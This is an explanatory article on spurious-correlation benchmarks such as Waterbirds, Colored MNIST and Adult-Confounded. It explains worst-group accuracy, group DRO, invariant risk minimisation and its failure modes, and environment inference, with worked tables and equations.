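# Spurious-correlation benchmark datasets: the feature each one wants learned and the feature it tempts models to use

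## What these benchmarks test and how they are scored

A spurious-correlation benchmark is a dataset for testing whether a classifier has learned the intended task or relies on something else that happened to accompany the right answers during training. In the standard example, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an image network to separate waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which most waterbirds had water behind them and most landbirds had land. The network was right 97.3% of the time on average, but only 60.0% of the time on the kind of photograph where it did worst, and guessing gives 50%. Much of what the network had learned was the background. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, got nearly the same result on the same data and identified the worst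 kind as waterbirds on land, which make up only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs.

Ordinary testing does not catch this, because the test data is usually held back from the same collection and shows the birds against the same backgrounds. As Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, a classifier that relies on the background will still score well on such a test and will do badly only when the backgrounds change. Researchers therefore use datasets in which someone has added a misleading cue, recorded one that was already there, or set aside data from a different source. They have reused a small set of these for years: Colored MNIST, Adult-Confounded, Waterbirds (the birds above), CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and Camelyon17. Recent work still uses them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations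 and Label Noise* (2026), for instance, reports results on four of the seven.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset with a task, together with a metric for ranking methods on it, and the choice of metric matters a good deal.

### Features, attributes, groups and environments

The *label* is the answer the classifier should give, such as "waterbird". An *intended feature* is one that people want the classifier to use, such as the shape of the bill and feet, and its relation to the label holds in every setting. A *spurious feature* is another part of the input that predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. Intended features are also called *core*, *invariant* or *task-relevant* features, and spurious ones are also called *shortcut* or *surrogate* features. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,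 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also uses the name *Clever Hans*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

To measure how much a network relies on a spurious feature, researchers need a record of that feature. This record, called the *spurious attribute*, is a column in the data file that labels each photograph, for example as "land" or "water". The label is only a proxy, because the network may be responding to green leaves or to the upright lines of a bamboo forest, and researchers cannot tell which from the column.

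Sagawa and colleagues form a *group* for each pairing of an attribute value with a label, so |A| possible attribute values and |Y| possible labels give m = |A| × |Y| groups. Two kinds of bird on two backgrounds make four groups, and MultiNLI's three labels and yes-or-no attribute make six. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the same pairing in its formal definition. A group in which the training correlation fails, such as waterbirds on land, is a *minority group*. It is small almost by definition, because a strong correlation has few exceptions.

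An *environment*, or *domain*, is a part of the data collected or generated under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one country or one camera. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries. In the first set, 80% of the cows stand in green pasture, and in the second, 90% do. Grass is associated with cows in both sets, but the strength of the association varies, while the features that make a cow recognisable are present in both. The variation is a reason to discard grass as a cue.

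Every example in a group has the same label and the same attribute, so the group contains no correlation between them for a model to exploit. An environment does contain that correlation, and its strength differs between environments. The two terms are easy to confuse, and Creager and colleagues use them interchangeably.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Most classifiers come out of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which is the technical name for ordinary training. It looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

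$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is the input, y is the label, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. Every example has equal weight, so a group's weight is proportional to its size. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the total weight.

*Average accuracy* is the share of all test examples that the classifier gets right. *Worst-group accuracy* is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. This is the main score for most of these datasets, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) is one of many papers that use it as the primary metric.

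An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Three classifiers are tested on 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, with most of the cows on grass and most of the camels on sand. The first classifier uses only the landscape, the second uses both the landscape and the animal, and the third uses only the animal. The third is right 90% of the time, whatever the background.

| Group | Photographs | Landscape only | Mixed | Animal only |
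|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 450 | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 450 | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| **Average accuracy** | 1,000 | 90.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 40% | 90% |

The mixed classifier has the highest average accuracy of the three, and the rule that ignores the animal ties with the one that ignores the landscape. Worst-group accuracy ranks them very differently. The first classifier is a *spurious-only rule*, the best predictor that uses only the spurious attribute. Its average accuracy, here 90%, is a useful measure of how tempting the cue is.

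The mixed classifier's lead on average is no accident. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the animal could equally well be either. Of the 500 photographs with grass, 450 show cows, so "cow" is the right guess nine times in ten. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, express the general point with Bayes' theorem. They treat an input as made up of core features and an attribute a, and split the probability of a label into three factors:

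$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\mathrm{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\mathrm{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\mathrm{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\mathrm{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The middle factor exceeds 1 when the attribute turns up more often with this label than the core features alone would lead one to expect. It then pushes up the probability of the label, and quite rightly, so long as the test data resemble the training data. ERM is not malfunctioning when it produces a model that uses the scenery. (Neural networks also tend to favour features that are easy to compute, which adds to the pull.)

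Both scores need careful interpretation. Average accuracy depends on the proportion of each group in the test set. If the four groups are weighted equally, the mixed classifier's average accuracy drops from 93.2% to 74%. The Waterbirds test set is better balanced than its training set, so Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy of each group and weight the results by the training proportions. The 97.3% in the opening example is an average weighted this way.

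Worst-group accuracy can depend on very few examples. In the table, a single photograph of a cow on sand changes it by two points. The *Reproducibility study* attributes some erratic results to validation sets (the data used to choose between versions of a model) that held only two examples per minority group. A low score also does not prove that the spurious attribute caused the errors, because a group can be hard for other reasons, such as a rare label. Yang and colleagues treat class imbalance as a separate kind of shift and note that real datasets often contain several kinds at once. They also find that gains in worst-group accuracy trade off against worst-case precision. Precision for waterbirds, for example, is the share of images classified as waterbirds that really are waterbirds.

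### Training for the worst group

If the worst group is what counts, one can train for it directly. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) does so with the objective

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

where P_g is the distribution of examples in group g. For a given model, work out the expected loss in each group and take the largest. Then choose the model for which that largest loss is smallest. Under ERM a slight improvement on cows on grass can pay for a serious failure on cows on sand, because there are nine times as many of them. Under group DRO it pays for nothing as long as the cows on sand are doing worse. In practice the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss as training goes on, and scales each update to the model by the weight of the example's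 group. Every step depends on knowing which group an example belongs to, so somebody must have recorded the attribute for the whole training set. The finished model does not need it, since it takes only the photograph.

A bound on the worst-group loss also bounds the expected loss on any test population that is a mixture of the training groups. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. The bound gives no such guarantee for data that no mixture of the training groups could produce.

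Giving rare groups more weight from the start is a simpler alternative to group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some choice of weights over examples gives the group DRO solution when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). This result doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The same paper constructs a case with two data points in which group DRO holds the worst loss to 0.6 while every possible weighting ends at 1.0.

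But a large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones. Both objectives are then close to their minimum, so the choice between them should matter little. In the bird experiment, the ERM network reached 100% accuracy on every group of its training photographs and failed only on new ones. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points across three datasets when Sagawa and colleagues also kept the network from fitting every training example, either by strongly penalizing large parameters or by stopping training early.

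Group labels are expensive, so much of the later work tries to use fewer of them. *Discovering Latent Groups* sorts the methods it compares into those that use group labels in training, those that use them only on the validation set, and those that use none. Creager and colleagues try to avoid them in training by using the biases of an ordinary ERM model to infer a split of the data. Reporting worst-group accuracy still requires group labels on the test set.

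### Three designs for the test

The seven datasets do not all test in the same way.

In one design, the test set contains the same groups as the training set but in different proportions. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this *subpopulation shift* in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, and the usual score is accuracy on the worst group. Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI all follow this design. The Waterbirds test set spreads each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds, while CelebA keeps the original dataset's split between training and test images. CivilComments scores a model on the worst of a number of demographic subpopulations. MultiNLI uses a random split, which Sagawa and colleagues made because the official test set was accessible only through online leaderboards. A random split leaves the proportions about the same, so the shift in MultiNLI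 comes from the scoring, since worst-group accuracy measures how the model would do if the whole test population looked like that group.

A second design *reverses the correlation at test time*. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label for 80% and 90% of the digits in the two training environments, but for only 10% in the test set. Adult-Confounded makes sex and race predictive of income in training, then reverses the pattern in the test set. Plain accuracy on the reversed test set is enough as a score, and accuracy below chance is a clear sign of failure. Creager and colleagues report 13.8% accuracy for ERM on Colored MNIST, where guessing gives 50%.

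Formally, reversal is an extreme case of changed proportions, since all the groups are present in training. Some papers, including *Optimal Transport Reweighting*, therefore score Colored MNIST by its worst group. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) uses three test sets for Adult-Confounded: one like the training data, one with no bias by race or sex, and one for the worst case. Such choices can change the score a lot. In the invented cows and camels example, the same mixed classifier scores 54.8% when the proportions are reversed, compared with 93.2% and 40% on the other measures.

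The remaining design tests models in an environment that was absent from training, which Koh and colleagues call *domain generalisation*. Of the seven benchmarks, only Camelyon17 uses this design. Its training images come from some hospitals and its test images from another, and the score is average accuracy at the new hospital. The dataset does not label the misleading cue. A fall in accuracy shows that the model relied on something that did not carry over, but identifying it takes further work.

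### Who decides what is spurious

All of this assumes that someone has already decided which feature is the intended one. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but that definition fits machine learning rather badly. For example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. The link between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and a model could use the brightness to predict tides fairly well. Bell and Wang (2024), who give this example in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used causation to define "spurious". Many more called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (126) or is irrelevant to the task (104). Others did so because it does harm (80) or because a human would not use it (53). A paper could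 count under several of these criteria, and the criteria can conflict.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what developers or users intend and is rarely a property of the data. One of their examples is Waterbirds, which rests on the judgement that the background is irrelevant to the kind of bird pictured. That seems fair for a test of object recognition, but a birdwatcher trying to identify a distant shape on a lake should take the lake into account.

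More data does not remove the need to judge which features are intended. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues observe that invariant and spurious features cannot be told apart from the inputs alone. Data from several environments can help, but only if the spurious features relate to the label differently across them. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple linear model with Gaussian noise that if this relationship is the same in every environment, no amount of data will identify the intended features. Their model is far simpler than an image network, but the result is intuitive, since a spurious feature that predicts the label in the same way everywhere looks just like a reliable one.

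A cue that does vary in the data is unstable, but whether that disqualifies it depends on where people mean to use the classifier. For Arjovsky and colleagues, a correlation is spurious when "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did in the past, and that expectation has to come from outside the dataset. Bell and Wang add that researchers seldom say which future data they have in mind, and that no correlation would survive every conceivable change. In a benchmark with groups, its makers decide which cue counts as spurious when they choose the attribute column.

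## Colored MNIST: digit shape against colour

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test their own training method, invariant risk minimisation, and designed it so that ordinary training would fail. They turned MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, into a two-class task and coloured each digit red or green. The digit's shape is the intended feature, and its colour is clearly the spurious one because they added it themselves.

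### How the images are made

Every image goes through the same four steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 receive the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 receive the preliminary label 1.
2. With probability 0.25, the label flips. The outcome is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. A colour code starts as a copy of the final label, then flips with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.
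4. A colour code of 1 makes the digit red, and a code of 0 makes it green.

A handwritten 3 has a preliminary label of 0, which it keeps three times out of four. If it keeps that label, it is green with probability 80% or 90% in training but red with probability 90% in the test set. If its label flips to 1, it is usually red in training.

Colored MNIST flips a quarter of the labels at random, which limits the accuracy a model can reach using shape alone. A classifier that recognised every digit perfectly would be right 75% of the time in every environment, because a digit's shape is unrelated to whether its label was flipped.

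Colour does carry that information, because it comes from the final label. Had Arjovsky and colleagues copied the preliminary label in step 3, colour would match the final label in only 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 67.5% of the pooled training images, and it would add nothing to the shape. As it is, colour matches the label more often than shape does in both training environments:

| Rule | Training, colour flips 20% | Training, colour flips 10% | Both pooled | Test |
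|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

### Why the best predictor follows colour

When shape and colour disagree in the pooled training data, an accurate network should follow colour. Suppose an image's shape suggests label 0 and its colour suggests label 1. The label is 1 if the shape is misleading (probability 0.25) and the colour is correct (0.85), which gives 0.2125. It is 0 if the shape is correct (0.75) and the colour is misleading (0.15), which gives 0.1125. Label 1 is therefore nearly twice as likely, with a probability of 65%. When the two cues agree, the label they share is right 94% of the time.

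Shape therefore affects the best predictor's confidence but never the label it predicts. The predictor is 85% accurate on the pooled training data and 10% accurate on the test set, the same as a rule that ignores shape. More images from the same two environments would not change this.

Training for the worse of the two environments would not stop a model from relying on colour either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, minimising the largest loss across environments amounts to minimising some weighted average of their losses. In any mixture of these two environments, colour predicts the label correctly between 80% and 90% of the time, which is still better than the 75% that digit shape achieves. An objective based on the worst group would penalise a colour rule heavily if the groups were defined by label and colour, because the rule is wrong on every image in the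 two minority groups.

### Invariant risk minimisation

As with the grass in the cow photographs from two countries, the reliability of colour differs between the environments. When the cues conflict, colour is right 57% of the time in the environment where it flips 20% of the time, and 75% of the time in the other. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) is a way of using such differences. It treats a predictor as two parts, a representation Φ that turns the input into features and a classifier w that turns the features into a prediction, and it looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment:

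$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here R^e is the average loss in environment e. With the usual loss functions, the optimal classifier outputs the probability of each label given the features. The condition therefore requires each value of Φ to imply the same label probabilities in every environment.

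If the representation Φ keeps only the colour of a Colored MNIST image, red means label 1 with probability 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. The best predicted label is the same in both, but the best predicted probability differs, so no single classifier is optimal in both. If Φ keeps colour and shape, there is still no such classifier, because when the two features conflict, the label matches the colour 57% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. If Φ keeps only the shape, the label matches it 75% of the time in both, so one classifier is optimal in both. This is also true if Φ maps all images to the same value, but then the classifier can only guess. IRM also minimises the loss, so the shape-only representation is the better solution.

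Solving this problem exactly is hard, because checking the condition for any candidate Φ means solving a separate training problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version, *IRMv1*:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e} R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

Now Φ is the whole network and outputs a score, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1.0. The gradient in the penalty measures whether multiplying all the scores by a slightly larger or smaller number would reduce the loss in environment e. If a network relies on colour with a confidence suited to the pooled data, its scores are too small for the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and too large for the one where it is right 80%. Both gradients are then non-zero, so the penalty is non-zero too. The coefficient λ scales the penalty, and setting it to 0 gives ERM.

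### Results on the original dataset

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks ten times with each method. They included a greyscale network as an oracle, a comparison that uses knowledge an ordinary method lacks, in this case that colour should be ignored.

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
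| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best possible shape rule | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM does far worse than guessing in the test environment, though not quite as badly as a rule that uses only colour, which gets 10%. Its training accuracy is above the 85% that the two cues allow, so the network had probably also memorised some of the random flips. Compared with ERM, IRM is about 17 points less accurate in training and about 50 points more accurate at test. Its 66.9% test accuracy should be judged against the greyscale network's 73.0%, because the noise puts anything near 100% out of reach. IRM did not completely remove the influence of colour. For the same output score, the label probabilities still differed somewhat between environments, especially at extreme scores. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this was because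 few examples had such scores.

The 75% limit applies only to classifiers that ignore colour. A classifier that reversed the training link between colour and label, taking green to mean label 1, would score 90% on the test set. A result well above 75% is therefore suspicious, and tuning a method for test accuracy alone may favour classifiers that use colour.

Tuning is a weak point of the original comparison too. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by test performance but chose ERM's arbitrarily. For IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. This guards against a network that relies on the reversed link between colour and label, but nobody would have the test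 environment in a real application. Creager and colleagues got 65.5% when they reran IRM, but they used its default settings without further tuning, so their result does not remove the advantage IRM gained from the test environment.

The dataset also cannot show that IRM is better than some competing methods. Conditional domain adaptation, for example, makes the distribution of features for each label the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this method could in principle solve Colored MNIST equally well, because the mix of digits and the share of each label do not vary between environments. It would fail if the mix of digits varied, but the dataset does not test that.

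### When IRM fails

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits to find out what IRMv1 does in general. One bit stands for the shape (0–4 or 5–9) and the other for the colour. An environment is a pair of numbers (α, β), where α is the probability that the shape bit disagrees with the label and β is the probability that the colour bit does. The original dataset has training environments (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.1) and test environment (0.25, 0.9). With labels of +1 and −1 and a squared loss, IRM finds the shape rule on these environments, as intended, and has a test loss of 0.375. ERM has a test loss of 0.985, which is worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero.

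Kamath and colleagues then made shape more reliable and colour less so, with training environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), which one would expect to make the task easier. They compared ERM with full IRM and *scalar IRM*. Scalar IRM is an idealised version of IRMv1 in which the classifier can only multiply a score by a number and the penalty is infinitely strong. In the table, a positive output agrees with the shape, and the losses are for environments where colour matches the label 80%, 75% and 10% of the time.

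| Predictor | Output when cues agree | Output when cues conflict | Loss at 80% (training) | Loss at 75% (training) | Loss at 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full IRM has the same output in both cases, as a predictor that ignored colour would. Scalar IRM depends on colour even more than ERM does and has a higher loss when the colours reverse.

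The reason is that scalar IRM uses a weaker condition. Full IRM requires the label probabilities to match for every value of the representation. Scalar IRM requires only that no rescaling of the scores would help, which is a single equation per environment. Let a be the output when both cues suggest label +1, and b the output when shape suggests +1 and colour suggests −1, with the signs reversed in the mirror-image cases. The equation is then

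$$a^2\big[(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)+\alpha\beta\big]+b^2\big[(1-\alpha)\beta+\alpha(1-\beta)\big]=a(1-\alpha-\beta)+b(\beta-\alpha)$$

Two environments give two equations in two unknowns. One solution is a = b = 0, the predictor that always outputs zero, and another is a = b = 1 − 2α, the shape rule. When α is 0.1, there are two more solutions, the scalar IRM predictor in the table and the same predictor with its two outputs swapped, which reverses how it uses colour. Scalar IRM selects the solution with the lowest training loss, which for these environments is the predictor in the table, and that predictor relies on colour.

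Adding more environments of the same kind does not solve the problem. Both sides of the equation change linearly with β, so a pair of outputs that satisfies it for two values of β satisfies it for all of them. Kamath and colleagues found that scalar IRM still produces the same colour-dependent predictor no matter how many environments with β below 0.28 one adds.

With this loss, the two unwanted solutions exist only if shape predicts the label correctly more than about 85% of the time. In the original dataset it does so 75% of the time, so they cannot arise there. The failure is limited, however. All three trained predictors in the table choose the label that shape indicates, so all three are right 90% of the time in every environment. The failure affects their confidence, which cannot be detected by measuring accuracy alone.

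Kamath and colleagues also trained real networks on images, using 100 random choices of settings and training data for each method. On the original dataset, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they picked the IRMv1 network that did best on its own training objective, as one must without a test set, its test loss was notably worse than if it had always output zero. In the (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25) setting, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally well. The theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse, and this gap was more apparent with a network that processed the greyscale digit and its colour separately.

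### Changing the label noise

The original dataset differs from the two-bit failure case mainly in how often shape is right, and that depends on the label flips. Creager and colleagues tested the effect of these flips on ERM by varying their probability, θ. When θ was below 0.1, ERM learned shape and did well on the reversed test set. When θ was above 0.2, it learned colour and failed. The arithmetic puts the changeover between the two. Shape is right with probability 1 − θ, while colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data, so colour is the better cue once θ exceeds 0.15. (The experiment also exposed a limit of their method for inferring environments, which the next section describes: it did poorly at low noise, where ERM had not learned colour.)

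Arjovsky and colleagues had argued more generally that if some predictor makes no errors in any environment, driving the training error to zero is a reasonable way to look for it, although finding it may take data from many environments. With label noise, no such predictor exists.

In the standard dataset, colour is both simpler to compute than shape and a better predictor of the label. ERM would favour colour even if shape were just as easy to compute, so the 17.1% is poor evidence that networks prefer simple features for their own sake. The low-noise runs are a better test, because colour was still the simpler cue but no longer the more predictive one. ERM learned shape in those runs, so simplicity alone was not enough to make it rely on colour in these small images.

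### Other datasets with the same name

Several datasets are called Colored MNIST. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) use one with ten classes, where the label is the digit. Each digit has its own colour, which appears on 95% of its training images. Classifying these images perfectly by shape would give 100% accuracy, and classifying them by colour would give 95%. Shape is therefore the better cue, the reverse of the two-colour dataset.

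Researchers tried to find spurious features inside a trained network without any record of the spurious attribute. They broke the network's internal activations into a small number of components and looked for one that corresponded to colour. They found one in networks trained on the correlated colours, but not in networks trained on images where every colour was equally common for every digit. The first group had evidently learned colour even though shape alone would have been enough. This is better evidence that networks tend to learn simple features than anything in the original results, although it does not show how far the networks' answers depended on colour. Suppressing the flagged components gave mixed results on this dataset.

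A rule that predicts from colour alone scores 10% on both datasets. That matches guessing on the ten-class images with evenly mixed colours, but guessing would give 50% on the reversed two-colour test set.

Some papers report accuracy on the worst group, with groups formed from label and colour, instead of accuracy on the reversed test set. On the two-colour dataset, a colour rule scores 10% on the reversed test set but 0% on the worst group, while a perfect shape rule scores 75% on both.

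Published descriptions are sometimes unreliable on the details. Creager and colleagues report 25,000 images per training environment. Their main text gives the colour correlations as 0.8 and 0.9, but their appendix lists 0.8 for both. The code that Arjovsky and colleagues released is a more reliable source for the exact construction. Two scores may not be comparable if the number of classes, label noise, correlation strength or test set differs.

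Researchers still use the two-colour dataset, sometimes with extra information added. In the 2026 version of *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues add 256 pairs of images, each showing the same digit in both colours. Their method works on features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. It uses the pairs to estimate which directions in the features change with colour, then removes those directions before training a classifier.

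Without the pairs, ERM scored 17.02% on the test environment and IRMv1 scored 59.89%. With the colour directions removed, the scores rose to 67.89% and 70.27%. Bai and colleagues caution that these accuracies are not directly comparable with those on the original benchmark, because the features and training procedure differ. Still, modern pretrained features were not enough for ERM to perform well, as one would expect when colour is the better predictor in the training data. The pairs helped because they directly indicated that colour should not matter, which ERM could not learn from the labels.

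Vitry and colleagues moved their Colored MNIST results to an appendix. They consider the images too simple and artificial for a main benchmark, but useful for controlled experiments, because researchers can set the correlation to any strength and recolour any digit to see whether the network's prediction changes.

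## Adult-Confounded: income against sex and race

Creager and colleagues built Adult-Confounded from UCI Adult, a set of 48,842 US census records from 1994 that researchers often use to test whether classifiers treat demographic groups fairly. The task is to use 14 features, including age, education, race and sex, to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Men in these records are more likely than women to earn that much, so there was no need to add a misleading cue. Adult-Confounded makes the existing correlation much stronger in training and reverses it at test time, as Colored MNIST does with colour.

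The spurious features are sex and race, and the intended ones are anything else in the record that bears on income, such as education. The correlations of sex and race with income generalise in the original data, where each subgroup's share of high earners is nearly the same in the training and test sets. Creager and colleagues still treat these correlations as spurious to limit unequal treatment, which is close to the harm-based sense of the word in Bell and Wang's review.

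### How the resampling works

Dividing the records by sex and by race (Black or non-Black) gives four subgroups. Each contains both high and low earners, so these are not groups in the sense used for worst-group accuracy. Creager and colleagues kept the size of each subgroup and the original division into training and test data, and changed only the share of high earners:

| Subgroup | UCI Adult, training | UCI Adult, test | Adult-Confounded, training | Adult-Confounded, test |
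|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men | 31% | 30% | 94% | 6% |
| Non-Black women | 11% | 12% | 6% | 94% |
| Black men | 19% | 16% | 94% | 6% |
| Black women | 6% | 4% | 6% | 94% |

They did this by drawing records according to *importance weights*. The weight of a record with label y in subgroup g is the share that the label should have in the subgroup, divided by the share it had originally:

$$w(y,g)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y\mid g)}{P_{\text{old}}(y\mid g)}$$

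The training weight is 0.94/0.31, or about 3, for a non-Black man with a high income, and 0.06/0.69, or about 0.09, for one with a low income. Black women have a weight of about 1 because 6% of them were already high earners.

Men have a 94% chance of a high income in the training data and women a 6% chance, regardless of race. The planted correlation is therefore with sex alone, and race adds no information about income once sex is known. In the original data, income also varied with race, with 31% of non-Black men having high incomes compared with 19% of Black men.

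The spurious-only rule, which predicts a high income for men and a low one for women, is right 94% of the time in training and 6% at test. In UCI Adult, fewer than half the people in every subgroup have high incomes, so the most accurate rule based only on sex and race would predict a low income for everyone. The resampling turned a weak cue into one stronger than colour in Colored MNIST, where colour gives the right label for 85% of the pooled training images.

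### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

IRM needs to know which environment each training example belongs to, but Adult-Confounded has a single training set with no such divisions. Creager and colleagues designed *environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL) for this situation. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model by ERM and freeze it. This is the *reference model*.
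2. Search for the division of the training data into two environments on which the reference model violates invariance most.
3. Train a new model from scratch on those two environments, using IRM or another method that needs environments.

The second step uses the IRMv1 penalty in reverse. In ordinary IRM, the environments are fixed and training changes the model to make the penalty small. Here the model is fixed, and the search changes the environments to make the penalty large. Each example i has an adjustable probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e, and the search solves

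$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{e}\Big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big\|$$

where Φ̃ is the reference model, N is the number of training examples and w is the same dummy multiplier as before.

Suppose the reference model has learned only the sex rule, and its confidence matches its 94% accuracy. Rescaling its scores would not reduce the loss over the whole training set, so the gradient is zero. If one environment contains the people it classifies correctly and the other contains those it misclassifies, larger scores would reduce the loss in the first and smaller scores would reduce it in the second, so both gradients are non-zero.

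The first environment then contains high-earning men and low-earning women, and the second contains low-earning men and high-earning women. Predicting high income for men and low income for women is always right in the first and always wrong in the second. No single classifier that relies on sex can be optimal in both, so IRM strongly discourages using sex. Creager and colleagues prove that this division maximally violates invariance when the reference model uses only a two-valued spurious feature.

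The same reasoning applies to Colored MNIST, where the original environments are not very informative. The probability that a red digit has label 1 differs by only 0.1 between them, but would differ by 1 in an ideal split. EIIL ignored the original environments and reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM. Both results varied by more than two points between runs, so this is better evidence that EIIL can work without environment labels than that it beats IRM.

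### Dependence on the reference model

EIIL works only if the reference model has learned the spurious feature. In the low-noise runs on Colored MNIST, EIIL did poorly because the ERM reference model had learned shape, the intended feature. When Creager and colleagues replaced the ERM model with a hand-written rule that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

Choosing a reference model can therefore require some knowledge of the bias. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a reference model trained for one pass through the data than with one trained for longer, probably because networks pick up the background early. In the doctoral thesis *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023) accepts that EIIL offers no "free lunch", because it replaces human knowledge of the environments with the assumption that the reference model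 fails under the shift that people care about.

### Results on the reversed test set

Creager and colleagues compared three methods using small networks with two hidden layers. Test accuracy was 31.1% for ERM, 61.3% for adversarially reweighted learning and 78.8% for EIIL. Adversarially reweighted learning, which Lahoti and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a second model to find kinds of examples on which the classifier does badly and gives those examples more weight. Like EIIL, it does not need subgroup labels.

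ERM did much worse than guessing but better than the 6% of a rule that uses only sex, so its network must have used other features. All three figures are optimistic because each is the best of 20 evaluations on the test set with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Creager and colleagues argue that the order of the methods is still meaningful because each had the same number of tries. That is reasonable, but the extra tries may not help every method equally, and they found EIIL somewhat sensitive to how long the IRM penalty was active.

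They also ran EIIL without some of its parts:

| Version | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full EIIL | 68.7% ± 1.7 | 79.8% ± 1.1 |
| Inferred environments, no IRM penalty | 78.6% ± 2.0 | 69.2% ± 2.8 |
| IRM with random environments | 94.7% ± 0.1 | 17.6% ± 1.6 |

IRM gains nothing from random environments, and the resulting network relied heavily on sex. Most of the improvement came from using the inferred environments, even without the penalty. This is because IRM averages the loss within each environment and then adds the averages, so each person in a small environment counts for more. With the ideal split, each of the 6% who break the pattern would count almost 16 times as much as each of the others, and sex would no longer predict income under that weighting. The penalty added another 10.6 points.

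Full EIIL was also 11 points more accurate on the reversed test set than on its own training data. A model that ignored sex should do about equally well on both, so this one may have learned the link partly in reverse and predicted high incomes for women too often. Tuning on the test set rewards this error. In an extreme case from the Colored MNIST experiments by Creager and colleagues, a competing method called learning from failure scored 90.0% at test and 15.0% in training because it had learned the link between colour and label in reverse.

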